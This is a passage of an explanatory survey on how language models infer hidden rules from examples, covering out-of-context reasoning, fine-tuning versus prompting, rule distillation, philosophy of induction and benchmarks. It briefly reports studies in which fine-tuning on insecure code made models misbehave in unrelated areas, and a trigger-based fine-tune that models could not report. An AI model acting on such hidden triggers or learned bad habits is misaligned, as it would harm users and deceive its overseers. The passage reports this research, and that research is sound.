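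In the functions task, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 19 functions with random six-letter names and inputs from −99 to 98. Each input of each function appeared about 13 times in training, so a model could have done well in training by memorising 3,762 pairs. But GPT-3.5 could also write a Python definition for most of the simple functions, though it did poorly on those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Functions like x + 5 are common in pretraining text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with additions and subtractions of random constants up to 1,000. GPT-3.5 still recovered functions such as x + 883.

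GPT-3.5 could also invert the functions, giving x for a given f(x), although its training only went from x to f(x). Fine-tuned models usually fail to reverse facts, as with the invented celebrities described earlier. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned "add 14" can invert it using what it already knows about addition. No such general knowledge connects an invented name to its description.

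The coins task required the models to pool far more evidence. Each text depended on one flip of one of four coins, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance with 90% confidence. When asked which of the two figures was right, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. This difference let the researchers correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also learned a distorted version of the rule, as those trained on an 80% coin gave it more than a 90% chance of heads. A wrong answer about the bias could therefore be an accurate report of what the model had learned. The researchers checked this by rescoring the answers against the learned probabilities, but the results were inconclusive.

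A code name may make this easier, because it gives the model something to attach the rule to and hints that there is a rule. The mixture task has no such names. Each text shows three input-output pairs from one of two functions, with no indication that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to continue these texts almost perfectly but did poorly at picking out the two functions from a list, so again a model could apply rules that it could hardly state.

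After training, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at using the hidden value in all four tasks it was trained on, although in three of them it was no better at the training task itself. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the results varied a good deal between runs and with the wording of the prompt. They thought models of that time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences.

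### Hidden habits

In later experiments, the rule hidden in the training examples was a behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of these experiments by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, with no comment on its quality, could then say that the code they write is insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the tasks of Treutlein and colleagues, because in both the model finds a pattern common to many training texts. It also describes models that learned which sources to trust. Some training texts agreed with one source and contradicted another, and the models learned more of what the reliable source said.

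These models often inferred more than the examples required. Fine-tuning on 19th-century bird names made a model behave as if it were the 19th century, even on other topics. Fine-tuning on insecure code or risky financial advice made models behave badly in unrelated areas. "Use old bird names" and "it is the 19th century" fit the training texts equally well, so which rule was learned depended on the model.

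### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated what the weights had learned. They reran the locations and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, along with two tasks about taking risks. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra matrix, called an adapter, whose output is added to the original layer's output.

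When Wang and colleagues trained adapters on every layer of the model, it showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on locations or functions. It did much better when they trained an adapter on just one well-chosen layer. They think the smaller change leaves less room to overfit, meaning to fit the particular training texts at the expense of anything more general. So whether a newer model shows this ability depends on how developers fine-tune it.

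Training a single layer also made the adapter easy to study. For each token, they subtracted the layer's original output from its output with the adapter, which leaves the vector d that the adapter added. They collected 20 such vectors from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and compared each pair by cosine similarity:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|).

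Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In nearly every case it was close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was pushing the model's internal state along roughly the same line whatever the text was about.

Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. The layer's output h became h + v, with the same v every time. The model could still answer questions about the hidden function, though less reliably. They then trained steering vectors from scratch, adding them only where the code name appeared, and these worked at least as well as the adapters.

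They hypothesise that the model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or dividing by 4, along with everything it can do with them, and that training finds a vector that pushes the model towards the right concept. This would explain why a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food. If so, this kind of rule inference resembles selecting from the many concepts the model already has, because a single vector has little room for a procedure that the model could not already carry out. To test whether a model can get better at inferring new rules, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on some altered arithmetics and held out others.

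The learned vector did not resemble the difference between the model's internal states for "London" and for "City 12345". Training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different vectors for the same function, so several directions evidently have the same effect. The researchers could not identify the concept from the vector for locations or functions, but they could on the risk task, where the words that the vector for cautious behaviour made most likely included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

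In the last task, the model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play it safe otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples but could not report that it had a trigger. This was true with both steering vectors and adapters, so the experiment doesn't show whether some hidden rules are too complicated for a single vector.

### In the weights or in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the training texts in its prompt, without fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and no better than the baseline on locations, coins and parity. But they picked the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning, they did not let the model reason in writing, and they could fit at most 200 examples into the prompt, compared with up to 32,000 in fine-tuning. The smaller number of examples probably does not explain the result, since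 going from 10 to 200 made little difference. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the location texts in its prompt, but worse than a fine-tuned model.

Newer models can learn some hidden rules from a few examples in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports tests on off-by-one addition, where every answer is one more than the ordinary sum, so 2+3 gives 6. All the models had some success and improved with more examples. Llama-3 with 8 billion weights and Phi-4 with 14 billion were close to perfect after eight examples. The researchers chose the test sums so that the models could not copy an answer from the examples.

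Lampinen and colleagues found that learning in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, the opposite of what Treutlein and colleagues found. Besides the invented celebrities, they tested a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. For example, a model might be given one text stating that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and another stating that "abmes" are "rony" (warm-blooded), then asked whether "gruds" are "rony". The training set had 2,200 short articles. The tests used rephrased facts, reversed facts, conclusions from two facts, and categories with only one fact in the articles.

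Gemini 1.5 Flash did better overall with the articles in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller than on the celebrities. Fine-tuning even produced some correct reversals here. The other facts in the articles may explain this. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Both methods did badly on the categories with only one known fact.

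The grammar test described earlier, from Ghosh and colleagues, is further from reasoning. Their grammars build a string by replacing symbols step by step, usually choosing between two options at each step. One of their example strings takes 23 such choices, so its probability is (1/2)²³, or about one in eight million. Even a model that knew the grammar perfectly would find every string very unlikely, so the score shows only whether it finds a grammatical string s less unlikely than a string s′ one edit away from a grammatical one:

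score = P(loss(s) < loss(s′)).

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With 32 strings in the prompt, the most that every model could fit, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 models to 0.78 for Qwen models. Learning from the prompt worked worst when the researchers wrote the same grammar in tokens that models had rarely seen in pretraining. This affected fine-tuning much less.

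| Study | What the examples contain | Amount of data | Test | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Outputs of a hidden rule | Up to 32,000 examples in fine-tuning, up to 200 in the prompt | Questions about the rule | Fine-tuning |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Statements in invented words | The same, except that the prompt held an eighth of the largest sets | Reversals and logical conclusions | Prompt |
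| Ghosh and colleagues | Strings from a hidden grammar | The same, up to 1,024 strings | Telling new strings from near misses | Fine-tuning |

The training loss probably explains much of this pattern. Fine-tuning on "femp are more dangerous than glon" makes that sentence more likely, but also becoming able to say that glon are less dangerous than femp would not lower the loss further. Learning a hidden function or grammar does lower it, because the rule helps predict thousands of examples at once. The difficulty is reversed when the information is in the prompt, where a model can combine two statements to answer a question but has trouble estimating a coin's bias from 200 flips. If this explanation is right, the three findings are compatible, although they come from different models and no one has run all three tests on the same one.

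The tie that Ghosh and colleagues found on other grammars isn't evidence against Lampinen and colleagues either, because each new grammar is a new rule. Ghosh and colleagues made these grammars by changing between one and five rules of the original, and the training strings gave no information about the changes.

Ghosh and colleagues also repeated their comparison on ordinary English, using an existing set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Fine-tuning did better even on unfamiliar kinds of text, as earlier researchers had found. Ghosh and colleagues put little trust in this result, partly because models may have seen the sentence pairs in pretraining.

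### Training on a stated rule

A developer who knows the rule can state it. In the prompt, a stated rule can help more than hundreds of examples. On the altered arithmetics of O'Brien and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini got 71.4% of answers right with the rule and no examples, and 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. It is harder to get this advantage by training the rule into the model's weights. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, tried to do so with an invented operation, written @@@, that adds two numbers and then adds 1. This is the same as off-by-one addition, so 12 @@@ 30 is 43.

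They first tried two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Training on examples alone worked only when there were enough of them. Training on examples with the rule written in every prompt made the model better at using the rule when it was there, but the model did badly when the test prompt left it out. The model could answer correctly throughout training by reading the rule from the prompt, so nothing in training pushed it to store the rule in its weights.

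Their own method, rule distillation, uses two copies of the model. The teacher copy sees the rule and the question, and the student copy sees only the question. Training makes the student behave as the teacher does:

loss = KL(teacher's output, student's output) + α × D.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. D is the average squared difference between the two copies' hidden states (the numbers each layer passes to the next), and α is its weight. The student does not have to infer the rule from answers, because the teacher's behaviour already reflects it.

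The student got 55.8% of new @@@ sums right with 8 training examples and 97.4% with 32. The training sums had numbers of at most two digits, and on sums with three- or four-digit numbers, rule distillation again consistently beat fine-tuning on examples. Rule distillation also helped with a rule that has an exception, to write negatively about a fictional president's environmental policies and positively about his other politics. With 8 examples, 63.2% of the replies had the right tone, against 54.4% after fine-tuning on examples. With 64 examples, the figures were 78.2% and 70.3%.

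Part of the gain comes from the richer training signal rather than from the rule. When the researchers left out the hidden states and matched only the outputs, accuracy on the @@@ sums with 32 examples fell from 97.4% to 28.2%. The hidden states of every layer contain much more information about how the teacher reached its answer than an output such as 43. The teacher had also been trained on the same examples with the rule stated, and had its mistakes corrected, because these models often could not follow even a stated rule. Without that training, distillation worked poorly in a model with 7 billion weights and better in one with 33 billion.

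Lampinen and colleagues later used the same idea in the augmented fine-tuning described earlier. The model does in the prompt what it can't yet do from its weights, and is then trained on the result. But the training material is text, so the method doesn't need access to the model's internals. The researchers asked a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, and to draw conclusions by linking one document to all the others.

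In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models that were given the rules in the prompt scored lower when it also contained solved examples. The researchers gave 14 models a short commentary on a penalty shoot-out with altered rules, for example that a team scores by missing the net, and asked who had won. The models averaged 94.6% with the rules alone and 81.8% with the rules and three solved examples. However, the questions for the second test came from the half that models had answered worst in the first, so harder questions may account for some or all of the drop.

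### The small model that extrapolated

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that larger models are better at finding hidden rules. Albright and colleagues cite evidence to the contrary. They write that small models extrapolate to unseen cases in arithmetic while larger ones memorise the training examples, and that adding facts to learn removes generalisation at every size. Their summary is much broader than the experiment in their source, Barron and White's *Too Big to Think* (2025).

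Barron and White trained tiny transformers from scratch, rather than fine-tuning a language model, on sums and differences of two single-digit numbers. They held out the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5), which left 196 for training. The smallest model, with about 1,460 weights, answered all four held-out problems correctly in ten attempts each. Models with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million weights got all the training problems right and the held-out ones wrong every time. The result for "small models" therefore comes from a single model, and the smallest of the "larger" ones is less than a millionth of the size of Llama-2-7B.

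The smallest model had not learned to add either. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with two single-digit numbers, it got 0% of the sums and 4.75% of the differences right. It had filled in four missing entries of a table after seeing the other 196, which Barron and White themselves describe as narrow extrapolation. The scores are also each model's best at any point in training, judged by a measure that included the held-out problems, which inflates the scores of a model whose accuracy fluctuates.

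The claim about facts rests on the same model. When Barron and White added 50 sentences naming capital cities to the training set, the smallest model got only 31% of the sums, 39% of the differences and 2% of the capitals right. It had not learned even its training data, so its failure on the held-out problems is weak evidence about generalisation. The larger models got none of the held-out problems right before or after the facts were added.

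Barron and White propose that a model without room to store every answer has to find something shorter, such as a rule. This is plausible for 196 problems, since a few thousand weights are enough to store all the answers. They checked that differences in regularisation did not cause the result, and they trained the largest model for 1.5 million steps in case it learned the rule late, which it did not. But GPT-2 is far larger than any of their models, and it could fill small gaps in its table of sums when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it. GPT-2 had been pretrained, and its table had 10,000 entries. Wang and colleagues' account also suggests that pretraining should matter, because a model that already represents addition can find the rule without building it from a few hundred answers.

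## Why inferring a rule from examples is hard

A rule that reads four binary digits and answers yes or no has 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. It can answer either way on each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules. Eight distinct examples fix eight of the sixteen answers, so 2⁸ = 256 rules still fit. On any input outside the examples, half of those rules answer yes and half answer no. A learner that treats every rule that fits as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the other inputs. This is still true after 15 examples, when two rules remain and give different answers for the last input.

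Examples help only a learner who already prefers some rules to others. Suppose there are four binary inputs and the learner considers only "and" rules, such as "the first input is 1 and the third is 0". Each input must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, which makes 81 rules, and the rule that always answers no makes 82. Four well-chosen examples can then identify the rule. If 1100 and 1111 both get a yes, the last two inputs don't matter, because each took both values. If 0111 and 1011 both get a no, the first two inputs must both be 1. Without the restriction to "and" rules, the same four examples would leave 4,096 possible rules. But if the true rule is not an "and" rule, this learner will end up with a wrong rule or none.

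### Grue emeralds and short descriptions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form and the same confirming cases, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2031.

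The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this does not rule it out, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that the form of a generalisation cannot show whether its past instances support it. His solution was that people should prefer words like "green" that they have already used in many predictions, so he did not treat "grue" as an equally good guess. The same problem arises in arithmetic, where the rule "add 5 if both numbers are below 100, otherwise add 6" fits every two-digit example of "add 5".

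A more general preference is for rules with short descriptions. The minimum description length principle selects the rule R that minimises

L(R) + L(D | R),

where L(R) is the rule's description length in bits and L(D | R) is the number of bits needed to write down the example outputs once the rule is known. If R predicts every output, the second term is zero. Eight yes-or-no outputs cost only eight bits to list, so a rule has to be very short to beat the list. With a thousand outputs, almost any rule that a person could state would beat it.

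The length of a rule's description depends on the language used, and "grue" is short in a language that has the word. A theorem shows that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of a rule's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between them. With few examples, though, that number can exceed all the differences in length between the candidate rules. No program can find the shortest description in every case. The shortest rule that fits the examples may also be wrong, as with the shortcuts that transformers learned from whole chains of thought.

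Even a learner with a sensible preference may never know that it has found the rule. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an endless series of examples and names a rule after each one. It identifies the rule "in the limit" if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. Suppose the candidate rules form a list, a computer can work out what each one gives for any input, and the examples are input-output pairs that eventually cover every input. Then the learner can succeed by always naming the first rule on the list that fits the examples so far, because an example will eventually contradict every wrong rule ahead of the right one. But the learner can never be sure that no later example will contradict its current guess.

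Gold's best-known result is that no learner who sees only strings that belong to a language, never strings that don't, can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language contains every string of a's. If the true language contains only a, aa and aaa, a learner who sees those strings and guesses the infinite language will never meet a counterexample. But a learner who always guesses just the strings seen so far will never guess the infinite language.

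The result is about exact success on every language in the class, whatever the order of the examples, so it doesn't rule out a model learning a grammar well enough from text. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned models on grammatical strings alone, and the models could tell new grammatical strings from near misses almost perfectly.

A model may state the wrong rule because the examples fit several rules, because it can't find the one rule that fits among so many candidates, or because its bias toward a familiar rule is too strong for the examples to overcome. Before attributing the error to the model, an experimenter has to exclude the first possibility by checking whether rival rules also fit the examples.

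### Examples that fit several rules

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) made that check in *Beyond Prediction*. Their inputs have seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and each input is labelled "help" or "hurt". A hidden concept determines the label from conditions on three or four of the attributes, such as "the first attribute is low or medium". The concept requires all the conditions to hold, at least one of them, or at least a certain number, and the prompt states which of these forms applies. They then listed every concept of that form and removed those that contradicted the examples. The table gives the median number of concepts that remained besides the true one.

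| Hidden concept | After 5 examples | After 12 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 conditions | 1,013 | 24 | 0 |
| All of 4 | 2,091 | 88 | 0 |
| Any of 3 | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of 4 | 95 | 3 | 1 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 9,881 | 251 | 0 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 41,537 | 660 | 4 |

After five examples of an "at least 3 of 4" concept, more than 41,000 concepts still fit, so even a perfect reasoner could fail a test that stopped there, because the examples don't single out one concept. Liu and colleagues gave their models 100 or 200 examples. With 100, only one of the 48 concepts still had an alternative that fit the examples, and with 200 none did.

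More examples work so well here because the chance that a wrong rule fits all of them shrinks exponentially. A rival that disagrees with the true rule on a share δ of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If N rivals each disagree on at least that share, the expected number that fit all the examples is at most N(1 − δ)ⁿ. For 10,000 rivals and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.27 after 100 examples. In the class of all 65,536 rules on four binary variables, by contrast, the closest rivals each disagree with the true rule on only one of the 16 possible inputs, and only an example of that input can rule them out.

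The number of examples needed also depends on chance, since 72% to 96% of the variation in that number came from which examples the researchers happened to draw and the rest from differences between concepts. Examples labelled "help" eliminated most rival rules for "all" concepts, because such an example shows that every condition held, while examples labelled "hurt" did so for "any" concepts. Two experiments with the same rule and the same number of examples may therefore differ in how much they narrow down the possible rules.

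Examples often settle the answer to a particular question before they settle the rule. In this experiment, they determined the answers to 82.4% of the test questions while at least one rival concept still fit the examples, because the rivals agreed on those questions. This may partly explain why the models that Li and colleagues tested on five lists of digits predicted new outputs more often than they stated the rule. However, ambiguity was probably a smaller problem there, because an output such as [11, 11, 7] eliminates more rivals than a yes or no.

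The four models that Liu and colleagues tested still inferred the rules poorly after the ambiguity was removed. These were open models from 2024 and early 2025 with 24 to 72 billion weights. They answered 67% to 83% of new questions correctly, but a program applying the concepts they stated got only 50% to 63% right, where guessing would give 50%. The models never identified exactly the attributes that mattered, and on average listed about seven of the seven or eight. Asking them to reason in writing or revise their own answers did not consistently help. However, a version of Qwen2.5 with only 7 billion weights recovered 97% of the "at least" concepts after fine-tuning on similar ones, so a language model can do the task.

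A good reasoner would also notice when the evidence does not settle a question. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests this with invented languages. Each problem has 128 possible combinations of vocabulary and grammar, and the clues rule out all but 16. For half of the questions, the remaining combinations all give the same answer. For the other half they don't, and the model has to recognise which kind of question it faces. The questions are designed so that known shortcuts score exactly 50%. Without written reasoning, a model with 235 billion weights did not completely solve any of the 192 groups of problems. With written reasoning, it solved 11.

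### Choosing among explanations that all fit

A model may find a hypothesis that explains every observation but miss the simplest one. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with invented categories. One problem states that rompuses and sarpers are dalpists, that Amy is a rompus, Pamela a sarper and Jerry a dalpist, and that all three are rainy. The intended hypothesis is "dalpists are rainy". "Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also explains the observations, but it takes three statements.

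Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and strongly correct if it matches the intended hypotheses. They also measure quality as

quality = (average uses per hypothesis) / (average uses per intended hypothesis),

where a use is one appearance in an explanation of an observation. In one of their examples, three intended hypotheses have nine uses between them and a rival set of five has ten, so the rival's quality is (10/5)/(9/3) = 0.67. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

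All the models scored above 80% on both kinds of correctness on the easiest problems, which had a single hidden hypothesis and one level of categories. With several hidden hypotheses, adding a second level lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The deepest problems had about 47 background statements and 20 observations.

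The newer models in the study, GPT-5.4 and o3, consistently beat Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model. With few levels they often explained nearly all the observations but matched the intended hypotheses noticeably less often. Common errors included turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", adding unnecessary hypotheses, and repeating an observation as if it were an explanation.

Whether all of these count as failures of inference depends on why simplicity is a good guide. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, though nobody in the problem has observed a gergit. The longer answer doesn't imply this. In their sample prompt, Sun and Saparov ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, not for the fewest hypotheses. They also defend their quality score with a Bayesian argument that a theory with fewer new assumptions is more probable if the learner starts out giving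 such theories a higher probability. That starting point is itself the preference for simplicity, so the argument would not persuade someone who doubted that preference. Their human judges agreed with the score on 79% of questions, but had been told to prefer the more concise hypothesis.

### One rule fits, but it is hard to find

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that theorists had already proved a modest set of examples is enough to infer, and a fast algorithm can recover them from such a set. Each rule turns one string of letters into another by changing or deleting letters according to their neighbours. For example, b ∘ a → b means that an a becomes a b when it comes directly after a b. With a window of size k, each change depends on the letter and on k − 1 neighbouring letters.

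For a window of 2 and the letters a and b, the sufficient examples are all the strings of one or two letters:

a → a, b → b, aa → aa, ab → ab, ba → bb, bb → bb.

Only ba changes, so the rule is b ∘ a → b, meaning that a becomes b after b. But these six examples fit two different functions. If the condition refers to the input, baa becomes bba, because the last a follows an a in the input. If it refers to the output written so far, baa becomes bbb, because the last a follows a b there. Hua and colleagues therefore told the models the window size, the alphabet and which of three classes the function belonged to. These classes are among the simplest in the theory of string functions, and their changes depend on earlier letters of the input, earlier letters of the output, or later letters of the output. As in the experiments with number bases, the examples identify the rule only if the learner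 knows what kind of rule to look for.

The strictest score, compatibility, is the percentage of functions for which the model's rules reproduce every example in the prompt. The table shows it for the first class, with a four-letter alphabet and twice as many examples as theory requires. Each figure comes from ten functions, so a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to one function.

| Model | Window 2, one rule | Window 2, three rules | Window 4, one rule | Window 4, three rules |
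|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 |

Every model did worse with a wider window, and a longer description hurt performance most when the window was wide. Alphabet size mattered much less. Even where o3-mini almost never reproduced all the examples, it often found part of the answer. With a window of 4 and three rules, it recovered 73% of the individual rules. The models' most common error was missing a rule completely, followed by stating a condition too broadly.

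With a window of 4 and four letters, the minimal set has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 examples. By the researchers' count, there are about 2.8 million ways to choose three rules, too many for a model to write out and check one by one, but it could instead go through the examples and note which letters changed. That takes hundreds of comparisons without error, so some of these failures may come from mistakes in reading a long list rather than from a lack of good hypotheses.

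In these tests, compatibility fell steeply as the number of examples grew, even though extra examples should never make a rule harder to identify. Repeating the same examples to lengthen the prompt lowered it much less. Scoring was no stricter with more examples, because any rules of the stated kind that reproduce the minimal set also reproduce every other example. The drop apparently came from having more distinct cases to reconcile. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, by contrast, surplus examples mostly made no difference.

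The overall scores depend heavily on how the researchers weight the problems. For the same answers on a larger set with five to eight letters and three to five rules, o3-mini's compatibility was 5.7% when the weights grew in proportion to the number of possible contexts, and 33.9% when they grew with the logarithm of that number.

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before. On SLR-Bench, another benchmark of inferring logical rules, the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists average scores of 81.8% for GPT-5 and 80.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both were perfect or nearly so on the two easier tiers. GPT-5 scored 77% on the medium tier and 50% on the hard one, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and 54%. The newer models can infer many hidden rules, but their accuracy still falls as the rules become more complicated.

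### Beliefs that the examples don't change

Suppose a learner starts out a million times more confident that the plus sign means ordinary addition than that it means "add 5". If it is certain that the examples are correct, the single example 2+3=10 rules out ordinary addition. If it thinks that one example in a hundred contains a mistake, each example of "add 5" makes that rule about a hundred times more likely relative to ordinary addition. Three examples bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes "add 5" about a hundred times more likely than ordinary addition. A strong prior belief can therefore override examples only if the learner doubts that they are correct.

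O'Brien and colleagues concluded that models don't dismiss altered arithmetic as noise and return to the ordinary kind. Liu and colleagues found something closer to a belief overriding the examples when they put hints in the prompt. When the hints gave the relevant attributes and their correct levels, Mistral-Small-24B recovered all the "any" concepts. When the hints also included one wrong level for each attribute, it recovered 16%, although the examples in the same prompt were enough to rule out the wrong levels. Results got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and concept form. But trusting a hint over a long list of examples is reasonable if the person who wrote the prompt usually tells the truth, so the result shows the influence of the hint more than a fault in inference.

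### Reasoning that made inference worse

Written reasoning can make models worse at inferring rules, even though it lets them propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this in altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack. Models read short records of play and had to state the rules, some ordinary and others special, such as one that ranks a poker hand of five consecutive primes above its usual value. Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. On one special chess rule, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The pattern was similar in the other games.

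Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If e is the distance between the belief and the truth, each step gives

eₖ = (1 − γα) eₖ₋₁ + γ × noise,

where γ is how far the model moves its belief at each step and α is how relevant its current sub-question is. Three kinds of error follow. In a breakdown error, the model asks an irrelevant sub-question, so α is near zero or negative. In a solving error, it answers a good sub-question wrongly, which is the noise term. In a summary error, it stops too early or too late.

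They also derive a best number of steps, after which further reasoning makes the answer worse. This does not follow if the steps are alike and independent, because the expected squared error after each step is then a constant multiple of the previous one plus another constant, and such a sequence can't fall and then rise. The result needs the extra assumption that later steps are worse than earlier ones, which may well be true of long chains of thought.

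Two people classified the errors of three reasoning models. Solving errors made up about 80% or more of the failures in every game, while breakdown errors accounted for 3% to 14% and summary errors for 1% to 8%. The most common solving error, at 40% to 61% of all failures, was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as by treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. This looks like a strong bias towards numerical rules, which the models may have acquired from training on a lot of mathematics. In other solving errors, the models generalised from too few cases or invented constraints that the record didn't support.

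The study is weaker evidence against reasoning than its title suggests. Three of the four reasoning models were small, two with 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has several hundred billion. Only o3 avoids this problem, and it too did worse on special rules. Each chess piece appeared at least three times in a record, but more than one rule may still fit three moves.

Marking the answers is also difficult, because differently worded rules can describe the same moves. One special piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On an open board, it can reach exactly the same squares as a piece that moves one square along a row or column and any number, including none, at right angles to it. GPT-4o marked the answers by comparing each stated rule with the intended one, so it would have had to notice such equivalences. GPT-4o was also one of the models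 tested.

Jin and colleagues improved the reasoning models' results without retraining them, by giving them a fixed sequence of steps (identify the pieces or cards, propose rules, check them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. These changes raised accuracy on special rules by 20 to 40 points in chess and dice, and in most games the reasoning models then beat the others. Part of the gain may come from the worked examples, which could show a model what kind of rule to expect. In *InductionBench*, where the prompt stated the kind of rule and the examples were sufficient to infer it, o3-mini did far better than the models that don't reason at length, even without worked examples.

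## Training models to infer rules

If rule inference is a model's bottleneck, training it to infer the right rule more often should raise its final accuracy. By the accuracy formula, raising the share of right rules from r to r′ increases accuracy by (r′ − r)(a − w) if nothing else changes. The model in the earlier example answered correctly 90% of the time with a right rule (a) and 20% with a wrong one (w), so raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase its accuracy from 62% to 76%.

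Training seldom changes only r. A model may also get better at applying rules or at reading the kind of puzzle it practises on, and either improvement raises its score. Tests on new inputs under a rule from training can't show that the model infers rules better, because it may have learned that particular rule. Rules held out of training make a stronger test, which gets stronger the more they differ from the training rules.

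### Examples made by deduction

Training a model to infer rules requires many sets of examples, each with the rule that produced it. Few such sets exist, but they are easy to make by starting with a rule and applying it to inputs. *ItD* (2024), short for "induction through deduction", describes how a model can make its own. The model looks at examples from a task and guesses several rules. For each guess, it invents inputs and works out the outputs. The researchers then fine-tune the model to infer each rule from its pairs. A guess that was wrong for the original task does little harm, because it is still the right rule for the pairs the model made from it.

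In fine-tuning, the model sees only one pair (x, y) at a time and predicts the rule f. At test time it combines n pairs with Bayes' rule:

p(f | all pairs) ∝ p(f)^−(n−1) × Πᵢ p(f | xᵢ, yᵢ).

Each factor p(f | xᵢ, yᵢ) already includes the rule's prior probability p(f), so the product counts the prior n times, and the first term removes the extra counts. In the made-up arithmetic, the factor for the second sum makes "double the sum" improbable.

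On 24 language tasks where each rule was a short instruction, Llama-2-7B scored 13.2 before training and 38.7 after. Most of the gain came from the generated data, since the model already scored 32.5 when given all the pairs in one prompt. On 250 tasks with lists of numbers, Mixtral, a larger model, improved only from 18.6 to 21.6.

ChatGPT applied all the rules in these tests, and its mistakes limited the scores. With rules that people had written, it scored 67.8 on the language tasks and 37.1 on the list tasks. Training closed nearly half of the score gap between the rules the model inferred before training and the human-written ones on language, and about a sixth on lists. But the trained model had guessed its training rules from the test tasks' examples. Only the test inputs were new, so these gains are little evidence of how well it infers held-out rules.

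### Practice on hidden logical rules

In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) kept the test rules out of training. Their method produced the logic problems in the SLR-Bench benchmark. For each problem, a program picks a hidden rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a long car". It generates trains at random and labels them with the rule until it has equal numbers going east and west. The model reads the trains' descriptions and labels and must write the rule as a line of code.

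The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on up to 1,000 problems from each of 20 levels, with the true rule as the target. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved.

| Tier | Trains in a problem | Conditions in the rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 to 6 | 1 or 2 | 61 | 96 |
| Easy | 6 to 12 | 1 to 3 | 10 | 56 |
| Medium | 14 to 22 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 20 |
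| Hard | 24 to 32 | 4 or 5 | 0 | 5 |

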